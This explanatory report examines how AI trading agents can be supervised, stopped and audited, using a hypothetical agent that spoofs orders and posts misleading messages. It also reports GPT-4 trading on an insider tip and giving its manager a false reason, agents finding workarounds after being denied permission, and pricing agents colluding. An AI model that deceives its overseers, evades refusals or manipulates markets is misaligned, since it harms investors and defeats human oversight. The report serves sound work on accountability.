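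ESMA's briefing shows that a regulator can apply rules written for simpler algorithms to AI, at least when a licensed firm is in charge. FINRA relies on the same idea when it describes its rules as technology-neutral.

The firms' answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because regulated firms have an interest in avoiding new rules. A firm that says it wants "clarity" may only want to know the minimum it has to do. Consumers, who would bear the losses, are more worried. In the consumer survey, 67% were highly concerned about a lack of protection if something went wrong, although one in five was open to letting AI make decisions for them.

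#### The case that the human is disappearing

Much of the opposing argument comes from the Review itself, which says that existing frameworks "were designed for primarily human-mediated interactions" and that it may become harder to show who is accountable as people move towards approving and observing. Freshfields adds that opaque decisions and models that change over time could make it hard to identify which manager was actually responsible, or hard for that manager to show meaningful control.

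Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, go further and call existing safeguards "obsolete, thus perilously inadequate". They propose detailed rules for every stage from design to use, with stricter rules for riskier systems, modelled on the EU's then-proposed AI Act. These rules would be excessive for licensed trading firms, because RTS 6 already requires testing, limits and monitoring. A firm that cannot meet those requirements with an LLM agent can choose not to use one, and RTS 6 still serves its purpose if it excludes agents that are too hard to control lawfully.

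The stronger objection is that the rules may not cover the companies that now let private customers do what once took a trading firm, since those companies may have no licence. The Review recognises a version of this problem and recommends that the FCA begin, within three to six months, a study of general-purpose AI models that influence people's finances from outside its regulatory boundary. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary, or leave the boundary where it is. The Review also suggests seeking stronger powers over technology suppliers that many firms depend on, which would help reduce the risk that agents sharing one model all fail together.

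Its proposal for "agentic finance" deals more directly with customers like Dana. The FCA would develop a framework for identifying agents and recording what their owners authorise them to do. A customer could give an agent a mandate with limits and withdraw it at any time, and firms could check that mandate before acting. This would stop an agent from spending more than its owner allowed, but Dana's agent stayed within its budget, so to stop it the mandate would also have had to cover how it could trade and what it could post.

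The Review says full autonomy "seems unlikely to sit well" with the current framework or with what the British public will accept. For the FCA's supervisory work, it recommends AI that advises officials or prepares actions for their approval, but not AI that acts while they observe. It also predicts that firms unsure who would pay for a loss caused by a customer's agent will require the customer to confirm each step.

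## Can human approval or a kill switch stop the harm in time?

The Mills Review predicts that brokers will respond to legal uncertainty by making customers confirm each step. If they do, they will be relying on the party least able to supervise the agent. Approval is one of several ways to keep control of an agent, and each would have had a different effect on the people who bought shares at $5.10.

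| Control | How it works | What it could have done in Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The agent proposes an order and waits for a person to allow it | Shown Dana every order before it went out |
| Monitoring | The agent acts while a person watches and can step in | Shown her the cancelled orders, if she had looked |
| Limits set in advance | Software refuses anything outside fixed limits | Kept the agent off social media, or from putting 80% of her money into one share |
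| Kill switch | One decision stops the agent's trading and cancels its open orders | Ended the scheme once somebody had recognised it |

Engineers call the first arrangement a human in the loop and the second a human on the loop, which Dana was in name only. In *AI and financial stability*, the economist Jón Danielsson (2025) says that finance still mostly keeps people in the loop but is moving towards having them on it.

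### The cost of approving every order

Suppose an agent busier than Dana's places 500 orders a day, and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take almost 17 hours. US exchanges are normally open for six and a half hours a day, so a firm would need three people doing nothing else. At $30 an hour, the checking would cost $500 a day, which is 1% of the money in an account like Dana's, and few strategies earn that much in a day.

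Waiting also costs money if the price moves. *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) argues that people cannot effectively oversee AI that runs at machine speed, and that in competitive markets, firms that remove human oversight gain an advantage. This is convincing for high-frequency traders but explains less about Dana, whose agent had to wait for investors to read its posts and buy. She probably had time to step in but wasn't watching.

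### How carefully do people check?

In practice, people do not spend two minutes on each decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, the day's tasks required 11, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

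One group had to allow or refuse every action. Its members spent about eight seconds on each decision and allowed 40% of the unrequested actions. That figure includes a phone call to the airport, which nearly everyone allowed and few would call harmful. Excluding the call, they still allowed about a third.

Asking less often did not help. For a second group, an AI model handled the safest actions and asked people about only ten, including all seven unrequested ones. People allowed 46% of those seven. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group did worst, with 60% of the unrequested actions going ahead. Its members had set most of their rules to "ask", and then said yes two times out of three. Rules set to "never" blocked the action, but people chose "never" for only 16 of the 140 rules. People in all three groups reported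 a high degree of control.

The experiment used no real accounts, so its participants had nothing to lose. Investors might be more careful with their own money, but they might also grow less careful after hundreds of prompts, and a session of 18 actions was too short to test this. Yan also added people to the third group after random assignment had ended, which makes that group's poor result somewhat less reliable.

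Other evidence suggests that attention fades. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. Those reports cover only failures, so they cannot show how often approval works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions a more encouraging finding by Anthropic that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. These users seem to move from approving to monitoring, which is a sensible use of limited attention as long as they keep monitoring.

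Even a careful reviewer can judge only what the prompt shows. Dana would have seen an order to buy 2,000 shares at about the current price, which isn't suspicious. The deception lay in the later cancellation and in posts sent through a different tool. To catch it, she would have needed to see the orders, cancellations and posts together, and to know roughly what spoofing looks like.

### The supervisor as a crumple zone

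A person who has little real control over a system may still be blamed when it fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

One of the examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the tank that mattered, so operators relied on another instrument, whose reading was misleading. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but points out that managers had ignored a recurring fault and that designers had built a control room in which the mistake was easy to make.

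A trading firm could pay a junior employee to approve 500 orders a day. It could then tell a regulator that a person had authorised every trade, even though nobody could have examined that many properly. The UK's Senior Managers Regime offers some protection against this because it makes the manager who designed the job answerable for it.

Robinhood's customers are in a similar position because they must monitor agents that they may be unable to stop in time. But the idea only partly fits Dana. Unlike a clerk, who cannot redesign the system, she chose the goal, turned off the approvals and let the agent post.

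### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented failure to stop a trading system happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never checked whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused the setting that had formerly switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders reached the eighth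 server, the setting switched Power Peg on again, and the server kept buying and selling after the orders were complete.

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Over the next 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders, and the monitoring screen did not display limits or raise an alarm. On average, the unwanted positions grew by nearly $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the orders almost at once.

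Knight's staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers began to run Power Peg as well. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for responding to such an incident, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Knight lost more than $460 million. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them, so some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what it had already lost.

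Staff at Knight Capital took 45 minutes to stop the trading, even though they had the skills, the equipment and a strong financial reason to act. A private investor with a disconnect button on her phone would probably not be faster, even if the fault was one she could notice.

### Kill switches and trading halts

RTS 6, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires an EU trading firm to be able to cancel all its open orders at once, which it calls kill functionality. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one faulty program without stopping everything. According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), the firm does not need a literal button, but a single decision by the firm must be enough to cancel the orders.

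Other parts of RTS 6 reduce the need for anyone to react quickly. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds, enough time for Knight's server to have made about 7,400 trades. The limit on how often a strategy can repeat itself works faster. Once a strategy reaches that limit, the system shuts it off without waiting for a person, and it stays off until a designated employee turns it back on.

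Exchanges can halt trading for everyone at once. US exchanges suspend all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if the fall reaches 20%. Trading in a single share also pauses if its price moves too far within a few minutes. A halt gives buyers time to return, as the five-second pause did in 2010. Because halts depend only on price moves, nobody has to work out which program is at fault, but an agent like Dana's would not trigger one if the rise from $4.00 to $5.10 took several days.

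### What a stop leaves undone

Cancelling orders does not reverse trades. When Knight's system stopped, the firm held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its loss came from those positions. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to plan how they will manage open positions after a shutdown.

Stopping an agent halfway through a strategy can add risk. Suppose an agent buys $1 million of shares and is about to sell $1 million of index futures as a hedge, a position that gains if the shares fall. If someone stops the agent between the two trades and the market drops 3%, the owner loses about $30,000 that the hedge would have covered. A good kill switch would block trades that add risk but let the agent or a person finish trades that reduce it.

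If Dana had disconnected her agent at the height of the scheme, the misleading posts would still have been online and some investors would already have bought shares. She would also have held 10,000 shares that she now knew were overpriced, and selling them would have passed the loss to the buyers.

#### The agent that sent everything

A crypto payment may be complete before anyone can stop it. On 22 February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small tip to a stranger on the social network X and sent its entire holding of a crypto token instead. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) puts the sum at about $250,000, by the agent's own account. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the same tokens at $441,000. These estimates are rough because selling that many tokens would push the price down.

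The agent's builder was Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee who had given it a wallet with $50,000 a few days earlier. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which he wrote as pashpashpash, traces the error to a crash. The agent's session had failed because a tool's name was longer than 200 characters, and Pash had to start a new session. The agent reread its old conversations and resumed its habit of tipping strangers, but it had lost track of the large stock of the token that the token's creator had given it. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance, saw 52 million tokens, treated them all as its new purchase and sent them.

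Pash found out when people began tagging him and calling his phone. A kill switch would have been useless by then, because the harm came from a single payment that nobody could reverse. A cap on each transfer would have prevented it, as would a rule that large payments wait an hour for confirmation. An approval prompt might also have worked, since a person can spot a mistaken tip of 52 million tokens in eight seconds.

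### The off-switch game

All of these controls depend on the agent submitting to them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have a reason to do so. In the paper's model, the agent wants whatever is best for one human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

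Suppose an agent finds a trade with a 90% chance of gaining $10,000 and a 10% chance of losing $40,000. The agent cannot tell whether this trade will gain or lose, but a reviewer may be able to.

| What the agent does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Switches itself off | No trade | $0 |
| Acts at once | 0.9 × $10,000 − 0.1 × $40,000 | $5,000 |
| Defers to a perfect reviewer | 0.9 × $10,000 | $9,000 |
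| Defers to a reviewer who errs one time in five | 0.9 × 0.8 × $10,000 − 0.1 × 0.2 × $40,000 | $6,400 |
| Defers to the same reviewer, and the delay halves the gain | 0.9 × 0.8 × $5,000 − 0.1 × 0.2 × $40,000 | $2,800 |

Deferring to a perfect reviewer is worth $4,000 more than acting without review, because the reviewer blocks the bad trades and allows the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, the agent never does worse by leaving its off switch enabled, and it does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

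In this example, deferring to a reviewer is worthwhile until the reviewer's error rate reaches about 31%. Yan's first group allowed 94% of the actions the task required and 40% of those it did not require. Deferring to a reviewer with that record would be worth about $6,900, so even fairly careless approval can be valuable if it costs nothing. Delay matters more than the reviewer's accuracy here. If waiting halves the gain, deferring to even a perfect reviewer is worth only $4,500, which is less than acting at once.

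An agent must be uncertain to have a reason to defer to a human reviewer. If it is sure a trade is good, it learns nothing from a refusal and will treat it as the reviewer's mistake. Sometimes the agent would be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not let a toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends their model and finds that, when the human is imperfect, an agent will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

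An agent has no such doubt if its builder rewards it only for profit. Today's agents do not calculate expected values as the agent in the model does, but they can still work around a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies them permission. This is often helpful in coding tasks, but a trading agent that cannot buy a share might buy an option on it instead.

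### Who else should hold a switch?

The game has a more serious limit when other people bear the loss, because it counts only the payoffs to the human with the switch. Dana's trade was worth $11,000 to her. If she thought only of her own money, she would have approved it when a perfectly obedient agent asked, and the investors would still have lost $420,000. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention adding a second human but leave it to future work.

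Most people in Dana's position are presumably honest and would stop an agent if they understood that it was deceiving someone, but they have no reason to check while it is making them money. Knight and Pash had a strong reason to intervene because they were losing money. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person overseeing an agent not benefit when its output is approved. A firm can arrange that by giving the kill switch to its risk department, but a private investor works alone, so someone else has to hold a second switch.

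The broker is the obvious candidate to operate the kill switch because it sees the orders and cancellations and can block one customer without affecting the rest. RTS 6 already requires providers of direct electronic access to be able to stop a client's orders and suspend the client's access. A similar duty for brokers that admit agents would fill much of the gap, although a broker that earns more when customers trade more also has a conflict of interest.

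Exchanges see a share's trading across all brokers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), the EU standard for trading venues, requires exchanges to be able to suspend a member and cancel its orders. The UK's version, the FCA's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*, provides for suspension on the exchange's own initiative or at the request of the regulator or the clearing firm that guarantees the member's trades. The member in Dana's case is her broker, so suspending it to stop her trading would also cut off its other customers.

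The model developer may have the fullest view if it runs the model on its own servers, because both the posts and the orders pass through them. It could detect a combination that neither the broker nor the exchange can see. But it would have to monitor customers' private financial instructions, and it could not do this if a customer ran the model on her own computer. Blycha and colleagues propose a "legal kill switch" that would revoke the authority recorded for an agent in their register. It would stop an order only if the broker or exchange checked the register before accepting it.

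More kill switches also mean more mistaken stops. If a broker's software misreads an honest trader's cancellations and she loses her hedge as a result, the mistake has harmed her. The broker's first step should therefore be mild, such as blocking new purchases while letting her sell what she has, and a person should review the case the same day. Cutting her off completely makes sense only if the evidence is strong or the harm is growing fast.

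### Could stopping many agents disturb the market?

Danielsson warns that shutting down AI might cause more disruption than it prevents, because financial systems come to depend on AI and many AI systems interact. The danger depends on whether the agents are buying or selling. Suppose there are orders to buy 10,000 shares of a small company, and agents placed the orders for 6,000 of them. If a platform switches the agents off, orders for only 4,000 shares remain. Someone who then sells 5,000 shares will fill every remaining order and may push the price down sharply, although nothing has changed at the company.

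For now this is a risk mainly for small companies, because retail agents control too little money to have much effect on the market for a large company's shares. The risk would be much greater if banks and trading firms relied on a few models and one of those models had to be withdrawn.

A mass stop should freeze positions and let their owners sell later. Cancelling orders already removes buyers, and selling everything at the same time would add a wave of sellers. RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and ESMA suggests gradual procedures for the same reason. A market-wide halt avoids part of the problem because it stops buyers and sellers together.

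Agents might also learn to predict a halt and sell before it comes, which would bring the halt closer. Danielsson and Uthemann think that crises could unfold in minutes or hours, too fast for officials to deal with case by case. They suggest that central banks commit to lending automatically when markets reach set thresholds. That would support banks in a general panic, but it wouldn't help people who bought one small company's shares on false information.

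RTS 6 requires each firm to test its own shutdown arrangements every year, but it does not require firms that use the same model to test what happens if they all stop at once.

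## Can an investigator establish why the agent traded?

Once an agent has stopped trading, a regulator or a court may want to know why it traded as it did. Ren and colleagues, who surveyed research on LLM trading agents in November 2026, propose a test of whether anyone can find out. A reviewer should be able to reconstruct a single decision from the records, treating the agent's own explanation only as a claim to check. That takes five things:

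- the information the agent had, including anything it retrieved from memory, and when that information arrived;
- the reasons it gave;
- the purpose of the order and the authority for it;
- the model version and settings in use;
- anything a person did to approve, change or stop the order.

### Why a record of orders is not enough

Brokers and exchanges must already keep records of orders, and with older programs investigators could usually work out what caused the orders. The SEC traced Knight Capital's losses to an old function on its servers. Michael Coscia's programmer could testify about what Coscia had asked him to write. But Dana's agent has no line of code that specifies when to cancel a buy order. Its order records would show a price, a size and a cancellation, and an honest trader's records might show the same things.

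An agent can also act on something it stored days earlier, so the investigator needs a history of the agent's memory. It is even harder to date what the model learned in training. One study in the survey tested six models from 2026 and found that their knowledge ended three to six months earlier than the vendors had stated.

An investigator can rerun an ordinary program on the same data and expect it to place the same order. Another study in the survey tested whether LLM agents repeat their decisions, using more than 4,700 runs on three kinds of financial task. The most capable models did so between 50% and 96% of the time. Some small models almost always repeated their decisions, but they were right only 20% to 42% of the time. A rerun may give a different answer by chance or because the vendor has updated the model since the trade. If the vendor has withdrawn the model, nobody outside the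 vendor can rerun the decision.

### Ten records of one trade

Ren and colleagues illustrate the test with an invented trade in Nvidia shares. On Day 1, an altered headline about an upgrade reaches an agent's news feed, and the agent stores a note that the company's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on Day 3 and orders 1,000 more on Day 5. By Day 9 it has lost money, and the firm starts a review.

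The reviewer starts from the loss and finds that the orders relied on the stored note, that the note came from the headline, and that the original news source never carried the headline. The reviewer then traces the headline's effects, finding both orders that depended on it and establishing that a bond trade on Day 4 did not. The broker's statement also shows a separate error: only 800 of the last 1,000 shares were bought, although the agent's own books record all 1,000.

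The survey lists ten kinds of record that such a review could use, starting with those that researchers keep most often.

| Record | In the Nvidia example | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | The upgrade should raise the price, with 90% confidence | The reasons the agent gave for buying, posting and cancelling |
| Time-stamped inputs | The headline and when it arrived | The news, prices and posts it read |
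| Model version and configuration | The model and instructions behind both orders | The same, including the builder's instructions and Dana's |
| Messages between agents | An analyst agent passes the note to a trading agent | None, if she used a single agent |
| Evaluation over time | Earlier calls made with 90% confidence were right 60% of the time | Whether earlier trades followed the same pattern |
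| State and memory | The note, written on Day 1 and read on Days 3 and 5 | Any note that earlier posts had moved a price |
| Order linked to intent | The Day 5 order, the note behind it and a check against the agent's limits | What each cancelled order was for |
| Human intervention | The head of the desk approved the Day 5 order | Dana turned approvals off |
| External records | The broker's count of 2,800 shares, against the agent's 3,000 | The broker's order records and the posts as published |
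| Replay on identical inputs | The Day 5 decision, rerun with and without the headline | The buy orders, rerun with and without the posting tool |

In the Nvidia example, the review begins because the firm lost money, whereas Dana made a profit. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which attackers corrupted trading agents and the median successful attack caused no loss. They conclude that reviews triggered only by losses would miss many compromised decisions.

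The Nvidia agent also went wrong because of a false input, which a reviewer can find. Dana's agent may have had accurate information throughout. A reviewer who traced its orders back might find only her instruction to earn as much as it lawfully could, followed by a choice the model made. The records would then establish the sequence of events but not why the model made that choice.

None of the studies in the survey records all five things the test requires, and the closest record three, so a broker that wanted to pass the test today would find no published system to copy. The finding covers only published research, and trading firms may privately keep more. It is also limited because one person classified the studies, often from summaries.

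### The strongest evidence says least about motive

Ren and colleagues rank evidence as an auditor would, mainly by how independent it is of the agent. From weakest to strongest, the ranking is:

1. **The agent's own account:** its stated reasons and confidence.
2. **Internal records:** the firm's logs of orders, tool calls and memory.
3. **Re-performance:** rerunning the decision on the same inputs or altered ones.
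4. **Model inspection:** examining the calculations inside the model.
5. **External confirmation:** records from an exchange, a broker or a blockchain.

This ranking is sensible for establishing what happened but less helpful for establishing why, because an exchange's records don't include the purpose of an order. They can confirm that Dana's agent cancelled an order after four seconds, but not whether it was trying to buy the shares. Inspecting the model could bring an investigator closer to the reason, but developers of commercial models rarely give outsiders the access this requires. Often the only remaining option is to rerun the decision with one thing changed.

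### Stated reasons and real ones

The agent's account ranks last because researchers have caught agents giving wrong reasons. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, researchers put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated portfolio, pressed it for results and gave it an insider tip. Most of the time GPT-4 traded on the tip, and it usually gave its manager a different reason. The researchers knew that reason was false because they had supplied the tip, but an auditor who had only the agent's report would have believed it.

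An explanation can also be wrong without any sign of deceit. In another study, models classified financial data and then explained which inputs had mattered most, but their explanations did not match the inputs that had driven their answers. A model writes its explanation the same way it writes any other text, so the explanation need not describe the calculation behind the decision. Training for profit can make this worse, because it rewards whatever reasoning comes before a profitable trade, accurate or not.

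An investigator can test a stated reason by rerunning the agent without the information it cited. Suppose the log records a good earnings report as the reason Dana's agent bought the shares, and the agent buys in 18 of 20 reruns with the report. If it still buys in 17 of 20 without the report, the report was probably not the reason. If it buys in only three, the report clearly mattered. The investigator needs many reruns because the agent's choices vary, and each must start with the memory and model version the agent had at the time of the trade.

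The agent's stated reasons are still worth keeping. If the log showed a plan to make demand look strong with buy orders and cancel them before anyone could sell to the agent, and the broker's records showed exactly those orders, together they would be good evidence of what the orders were for.

### Finding the step that mattered

Even a complete record may be too long for a person to read, so researchers have asked AI models to find the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the decisive error in each run, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes a run, and they were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

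The best method for finding the responsible agent, which gave the model the whole record at once, succeeded in 53.5% of runs. Finding the decisive step worked best when the model saw the record one step at a time, but this succeeded in only 14.2% of runs, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

Zhang and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o, and results have improved since. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model and a map of how each step depended on earlier ones. On the same runs, it identified the agent responsible for the failure 72.3% of the time and the step responsible 52.7% of the time. Better methods account for much of the progress. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) still used GPT-4o, but identified the step in 50.0% of runs from automatically designed systems and 32.8% of runs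 from a hand-built one.

Long records remain difficult. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) tested a method on runs that averaged 156 steps, and it found the exact step at most 23.6% of the time. An agent that trades for weeks could leave a record of thousands of steps.

Some much higher scores are misleading. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) found the faulty step in 90.9% of runs into which researchers had inserted an error, but in only 27.1% of runs that had failed naturally. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) helps to explain the difference. For two of the agent systems in that collection of inserted errors, a simple classifier that read one step at a time identified the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. The step's wording was enough to identify it, without any analysis of what had gone wrong.

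Whether an investigator can establish the reason also depends on what the log contains. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested five models on the same artificial failures, recorded in different amounts of detail. With only the fields that common monitoring standards cover, the models detected nearly every failure but located its origin at most 0.5% of the time. With full records, they located it between 33.8% and 97.2% of the time, depending on the model. When the record fitted two origins equally well, two of the five models named a single origin every time, even when told to check whether the evidence was sufficient.

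An AI investigator could therefore confidently accuse the wrong party. Ren and colleagues suggest using one only to draft findings. It would have read-only access to the records, run on a different family of models from the trading agent, and cite the records behind each finding. A person would then check the findings.

These tools look for the step that made a task fail. Dana's agent succeeded at its task, so someone would have to specify that deceiving investors was the failure. The tools also choose only among the agents' steps, so they could identify the first misleading post but not the builder's decision to supply a posting tool or Dana's decision to turn off approvals. Who&When calls the agent that made the decisive mistake "responsible", but that label doesn't determine who should be held accountable.

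### Logs that reveal tampering

A log is poor evidence if the party it incriminates can quietly edit it. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a piece of data, and any change to the data produces a different one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, calculates the fingerprint of each log entry as follows:

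fingerprint = hash of (previous fingerprint + entry number + content of the entry)

Here is a short chain for Dana's agent, with invented fingerprints. Real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Places an order to buy 2,000 shares | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Cancels the order | 7c1e | b904 |
| 3 | Posts a message about the company | b904 | 25fa |

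If the agent builder later changes entry 2 to read "Order expired", the entry's fingerprint becomes, say, e3d7. Entry 3 still contains the old fingerprint, b904, so anyone who checks the chain will see the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 would leave a similar mismatch.

The builder could get round this by recalculating every fingerprint from entry 2 onwards. To prevent that, the builder has to give the latest fingerprint to an outsider at regular intervals. If a regulator already holds 25fa, a rewritten chain that ends in a different fingerprint will not match. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that publishes these fingerprints on a blockchain. In the paper's tests, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events cost $2.30.

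A matching fingerprint proves that an entry existed by a certain time and that nobody has changed it since. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a match does not automatically prove who wrote the entry, whether anyone authorised the action, or whether the content is true. Someone who takes control of the machine can add false entries to a valid chain.

An intact chain does not prove that the log is complete either. If the builder's software never recorded the agent's posts, the chain would still pass every check. Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that establishing completeness requires comparing the log with a record the agent does not write. In their invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. An auditor compares the agent's log with records from the mail system that delivers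 the emails and the server that issues approvals. One delivered email has a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no approval on the server, which disproves the claim. The firm has lost the server's records for another email, so Zhao and colleagues treat the question of whether it was approved as undecidable.

In Dana's case, an investigator could compare the agent's log with the social network's record of her account. A post missing from the log would prove that the log is incomplete. Even if every post matched, the agent might have used another account.

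### Who should hold the records?

No one in Dana's case has all the evidence. The broker has the orders, the social network has the posts, and the builder probably has the memory and tool calls. The developer knows which model version ran and, if it hosts the model, has the model's inputs and outputs. Each company behind the agent might prefer to get rid of any record suggesting that the company ignored a warning.

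Bindschaedler and colleagues choose the custodian according to who is in dispute. A firm checking its own agents can use storage that nobody can overwrite. Two companies that already trust the same auditor can deposit the fingerprints of their records with that auditor. Publishing the fingerprints on a blockchain makes most sense for strangers who have not agreed on a third party to trust, as is the case for Dana's investors. But the blockchain would hold only the fingerprints, so somebody must still keep the records themselves and hand them over to the investigator.

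It seems best to leave the records with the companies that make them, require those companies to file cryptographic fingerprints of the records with an outside party, and let a regulator or court demand the records themselves. A central store would be easier to search, but a single breach would expose the finances and trading strategies of thousands of customers.

Privacy limits how much of an agent's log anyone should disclose. An agent like Dana's may have read the balances and order history of all her accounts, and its log could include these and the builder's confidential instructions. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt every entry under its own key, so an auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand can open only those three. This protection depends on cooperation, because a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read everything in it. The system in *aiAuthZ* can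 also erase the content of old entries while keeping their fingerprints, so the chain remains checkable. It should not erase anything before investors have had a realistic chance to discover their losses.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's raw reasoning out of the log, citing privacy, intellectual property and the possibility that some developers' contracts forbid recording it. Ren and colleagues count reasoning among the five things a reviewer needs. Little is lost by omitting the reasoning if it contains only an unreliable excuse, but the omission could also remove the only entry in which the agent set out a plan to deceive. Encrypting the reasoning and opening it only for an investigation would be a better compromise, although developers would have to permit this or the law would have to override their contracts.

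### Why collusion needs records from several firms

Suppose two firms' agents learned to limit their trading, as the programs in Dou and colleagues' experiment did. The first firm's records would show its agent trading cautiously, then aggressively after a large price move, which could be an ordinary response to risk. An investigator would need both firms' orders, with synchronized timestamps, to see that each agent was punishing the other for trading too much.

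The agents' reasoning would not establish why they traded either. In a pricing experiment that Ren and colleagues discuss, the most collusive model's reasoning openly stated an intention to cooperate, but otherwise did not reliably match its choices. The model whose reasoning best matched its choices still charged more than the competitive price.

A regulator with trading orders from many firms could at least measure how similarly their agents trade. A standard measure of herding from 1992 is the difference between the share of traders who bought an asset and the usual share of buyers, minus an allowance for chance. If 90% of 200 agents buy a stock when the usual figure is 50%, the measure is 0.40 minus about 0.03, or about 0.37. Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied it to agents trading in live markets.

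A high score would show that the agents' trades moved together, but the agents might only have reacted to the same news. To find out whether they colluded, the regulator would have to test the agents directly, as Dou and colleagues did in their simulation. The regulator would also have to collect the records itself, because competitors that shared them with each other would learn what they needed to collude.

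## Can accountability be built into the agent's design?

Most of the controls described so far depend on someone acting at the right moment. Dana has to read a prompt, the broker has to stop an account, or a regulator has to collect records. Designers could instead build controls into the agent, or into the account it trades through, that work even when nobody is paying attention.

Not every safeguard of this kind creates accountability. A spending cap makes an agent safer without making anyone answer for it. A mechanism builds in accountability to the extent that it passes four tests:

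- It names a legal person who answers for what the agent does.
- It can stop an action before it happens.
- It produces evidence by default, without anyone having to ask for it.
- The deployer cannot quietly remove it.

### Training the model to follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should refuse to follow illegal orders or to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. Dana's order was lawful, so the ban on illegal means is the relevant one in her case.

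O'Keefe and colleagues argue that programmers no longer need to translate a few fixed rules into code, as legal scholars once imagined, because current models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language. An agent could look up the rules that apply, keep track of changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. They want the law to place duties on the agent itself, which would be a large change from treating software as a tool. Developers would then have to design agents for high-stakes uses to comply with those duties.

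In spoofing cases, courts must work out afterwards what a trader intended. A rule addressed to the agent avoids this problem because a developer can train the model not to plan an order that is useful only if other people mistake it for real demand.

Dana had already told the agent to stay within the law, but a model may not obey such an instruction. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tend to prioritize doing the task well over staying within legal limits. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which gave agents harmless-looking requests and checked whether they broke EU law, also found them less reliable than the law requires. It did not test multi-step tasks, however, and Dana's agent needed several steps to deceive anyone.

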